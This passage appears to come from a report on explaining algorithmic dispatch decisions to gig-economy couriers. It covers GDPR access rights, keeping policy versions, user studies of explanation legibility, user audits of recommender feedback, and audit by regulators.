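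The test cannot show that the propensities were fair, because a policy that gives B a 1 per cent chance in every decision would pass it.

#### When the cause was other couriers' feedback

The dispatcher may have learned to prefer short approaches from deliveries that other couriers made in the rainy weeks. B's own record could be faultless. The platform could truthfully say that the system had learned from past deliveries, mostly by other people, that long approaches often lead to late deliveries. The platform would need a replay or a rerun to identify the rainy weeks as the cause.

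The GDPR entitles B to a copy of B's own data, but the rewards from the rainy weeks mostly concern other couriers. The platform could give B an average instead, but that protects the other couriers only if the group is large enough. If B and one colleague were the only couriers in a suburb and their average pay was €12.50 an hour, B, who earned €11.00, could work out that the colleague earned €14.00 (invented figures).

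B also has nothing to correct, because the record about B is accurate. But B could object that what the system learned on wet roads is a poor basis for decisions on a dry evening. That objection challenges the system's design rather than B's data, and B would probably need a union or a regulator to pursue it.

#### When the policy has changed

By the time B's request arrives, the platform may be using policy 35. If it deleted policy 31, it can test only how the new policy would have treated B. That wouldn't explain the decision B received, and the result might be more favourable to the platform if it has since corrected a fault.

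The GDPR gives a company one month to answer a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. The platform therefore has to keep each policy for longer than that, and preferably for as long as B could bring a legal claim. This need not take much storage. In a hypothetical case, a network with 10 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 40 megabytes, so saving a new version every week would take about 2 gigabytes a year.

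Frequent updates also make comparisons harder. The expert in CK's case wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule. A dispatcher updated weekly would have used about 52 policies in that time, and only one week's decisions would be directly comparable with B's.

B may also want to know how to get more offers. The 45 per cent chance at four minutes' distance is for policy 31, and under policy 35 moving that close might make little difference. The platform should test both versions and say which figure explains the past decision and which applies now. Otherwise, B might spend Friday evenings waiting near restaurants without getting more offers.

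### Whether people can use the explanations

An expert can audit a record that a courier could not understand, so Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability and legibility as separate principles for managing the risks of AI agents. There is much less research on legibility for the people affected.

Anderson and colleagues ran one of the more detailed experiments, with 124 people at Oregon State University who were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third saw bars showing each component of the expected reward, and the fourth saw both. Afterwards, all participants described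 how the agent made its decisions.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly more accurate descriptions than people who saw neither. Those who saw the reward bars, with or without the saliency maps, also did significantly better than those who did not. The corresponding result for the maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance. The last two comparisons include people who saw both explanations, so they do not show how well either works alone.

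The reward bars revealed one fault that was otherwise hard to see. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it had sometimes hit friendly units because it chose targets at random. The random choices later stopped, but its predictions still accounted for them. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Exploration during training could similarly affect a dispatcher's offers long after the exploration has ended.

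Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions, whichever explanation they saw. At three points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to take account of everything on the screen, while people without explanations could apply a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

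These results support giving courier B a short answer with details on request, which Anderson and colleagues also suggest. The results are weak evidence about whether B could contest a decision. The participants had a 20-minute tutorial, several minutes for each decision and no personal stake in the outcome, and 97 of them had played similar games for at least ten hours. All the explanations showed the agent's real calculations, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise a misleading one.

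A newer study, *Can you see how I learn? (2025)*, examined what people infer without any explanation. Participants recruited online watched six videos of simulated robots at different stages of learning two tasks, and the researchers sorted their inferences into four themes. The study does not show whether an explanation would improve these inferences. Couriers similarly try to work out how the dispatcher behaves from the offers they receive, but they can't watch it learn from the start.

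### Audits by users

Affected people can also collect their own evidence. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation published a study of the buttons that let YouTube users reject a recommendation. About 22,700 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button to each video. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterward.

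The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, a dislike 12 per cent, and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

A later study by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got different results. They used automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then test ways of removing it from the recommendations. "Not interested" worked best on the homepage, where it reduced recommendations on the topic by 88 per cent on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations next to a video. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they measured success differently and the automated accounts had much simpler histories than those of real people. In the same team's survey of 300 American adults, 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested"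 button existed.

Without access to a system's logs, user audits can measure how it responds to feedback but can't show why a signal has little effect. YouTube, for example, might give a dislike a small weight in its reward, or other signals might outweigh it, and only the company's feedback records could show which.

Drivers have used their legal right to their data to help reveal a pattern that no individual driver could have seen. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, who had obtained their records through data access requests. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, the drivers earned less per hour on average, and the company's typical share of a fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent. The drivers were volunteers and other conditions may have changed at the same time, so the comparison does not prove that the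 new system caused the whole difference.

Couriers could do the same with decision records. If A and B each requested only their own data and then shared it, they could match the entries for order 7731 and reconstruct most of the decision. This would work only if the platform left the order number in both copies. With data from a few hundred couriers, a union could test whether couriers who had been ill received fewer offers than others at the same distance.

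### Keeping records and deleting them

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A minute-by-minute log of every courier's location could reveal who attends a clinic or a union meeting. A platform can therefore cite privacy, sometimes with good reason, when it deletes the records that would have answered B.

The platform can limit the conflict by keeping only the network's inputs, under a pseudonym, and deleting exact locations much sooner. Once the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies, it would cover most complaints made promptly. B can also ask the platform to preserve specific records, because the GDPR lets people require a company to keep data they need for a legal claim, even when the company no longer needs it.

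Courier A might meanwhile ask the platform to erase A's data. The platform could refuse as long as it needed the entry for order 7731 to defend itself against B's claim. Outside such disputes, it may have to comply, and then nobody could repeat the decision with all the original inputs. Erasure also doesn't change the network, so a policy trained on A's deliveries would still reflect them, but the evidence of their influence would be gone.

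Testing whether the dispatcher disadvantages couriers who have been ill requires data on who was ill. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows companies to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not pass it to others. By the time a courier complains, the data needed to repeat the company's test might be gone. An outside auditor would need a different legal basis to obtain such data.

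### Other people's privacy, trade secrets and gaming

B's request also conflicts with A's privacy. B would understand the comparison most easily with both couriers' figures, but A may not want a colleague to know where they were at 18:42. Removing A's name does little to hide A's identity if B saw A collect the food.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. But in its judgment the Court did not specify how quickly an authority must decide or how the person can respond to material they have not seen.

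A useful answer often reveals little secret information. B can learn that distance reduced the chance of an offer without seeing the network's parameters. The case for secrecy is stronger if thousands of couriers request such tests and a competitor collects the results, because with enough answers the competitor could build a rough copy of the policy.

Platforms also worry that people will exploit what they learn. Whether this is harmful depends on the fact disclosed. If couriers learn that distance matters and wait closer to busy restaurants, deliveries get faster and the platform benefits. If they use an app to fake their location, other couriers lose work. If they learn that refusing offers lowers their chances, they may accept every job and cancel some later, which is worse for customers than a refusal. The platform could reduce this by verifying locations and counting cancellations.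 Hiding the effect of refused offers would be harder to justify, because the platform would be penalising couriers under a rule they could not know about.

### Who can check the answer

Since B can't see A's data or run policy 31, someone else has to check whether the platform's letter is true. A court can issue a binding order, but CK's case shows how slow this can be. An independent auditor chosen by the couriers may be quicker and have more technical skill, but depends on the platform's cooperation unless the law requires access. Under the Platform Work Directive, representatives of couriers who count as employees may bring in an expert to examine changes to automated systems, and larger platforms have to pay reasonable costs.

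A data protection authority can already demand all the information it needs, and its staff are bound to secrecy. It could load policy 31, enter the logged figures for both couriers and repeat the test with B four minutes away. It could then tell B whether the letter was accurate without disclosing anything about A. It would need complete records from the platform and some assurance that the network supplied was the one in use on Friday. If the platform had filed a hash of each new policy with the authority, the authority could check the supplied network against the hash for policy 31.

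No authority could do this for every complaint, but it would only need to check a random sample. If 5 per cent of a platform's letters were inaccurate, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one inaccurate letter.
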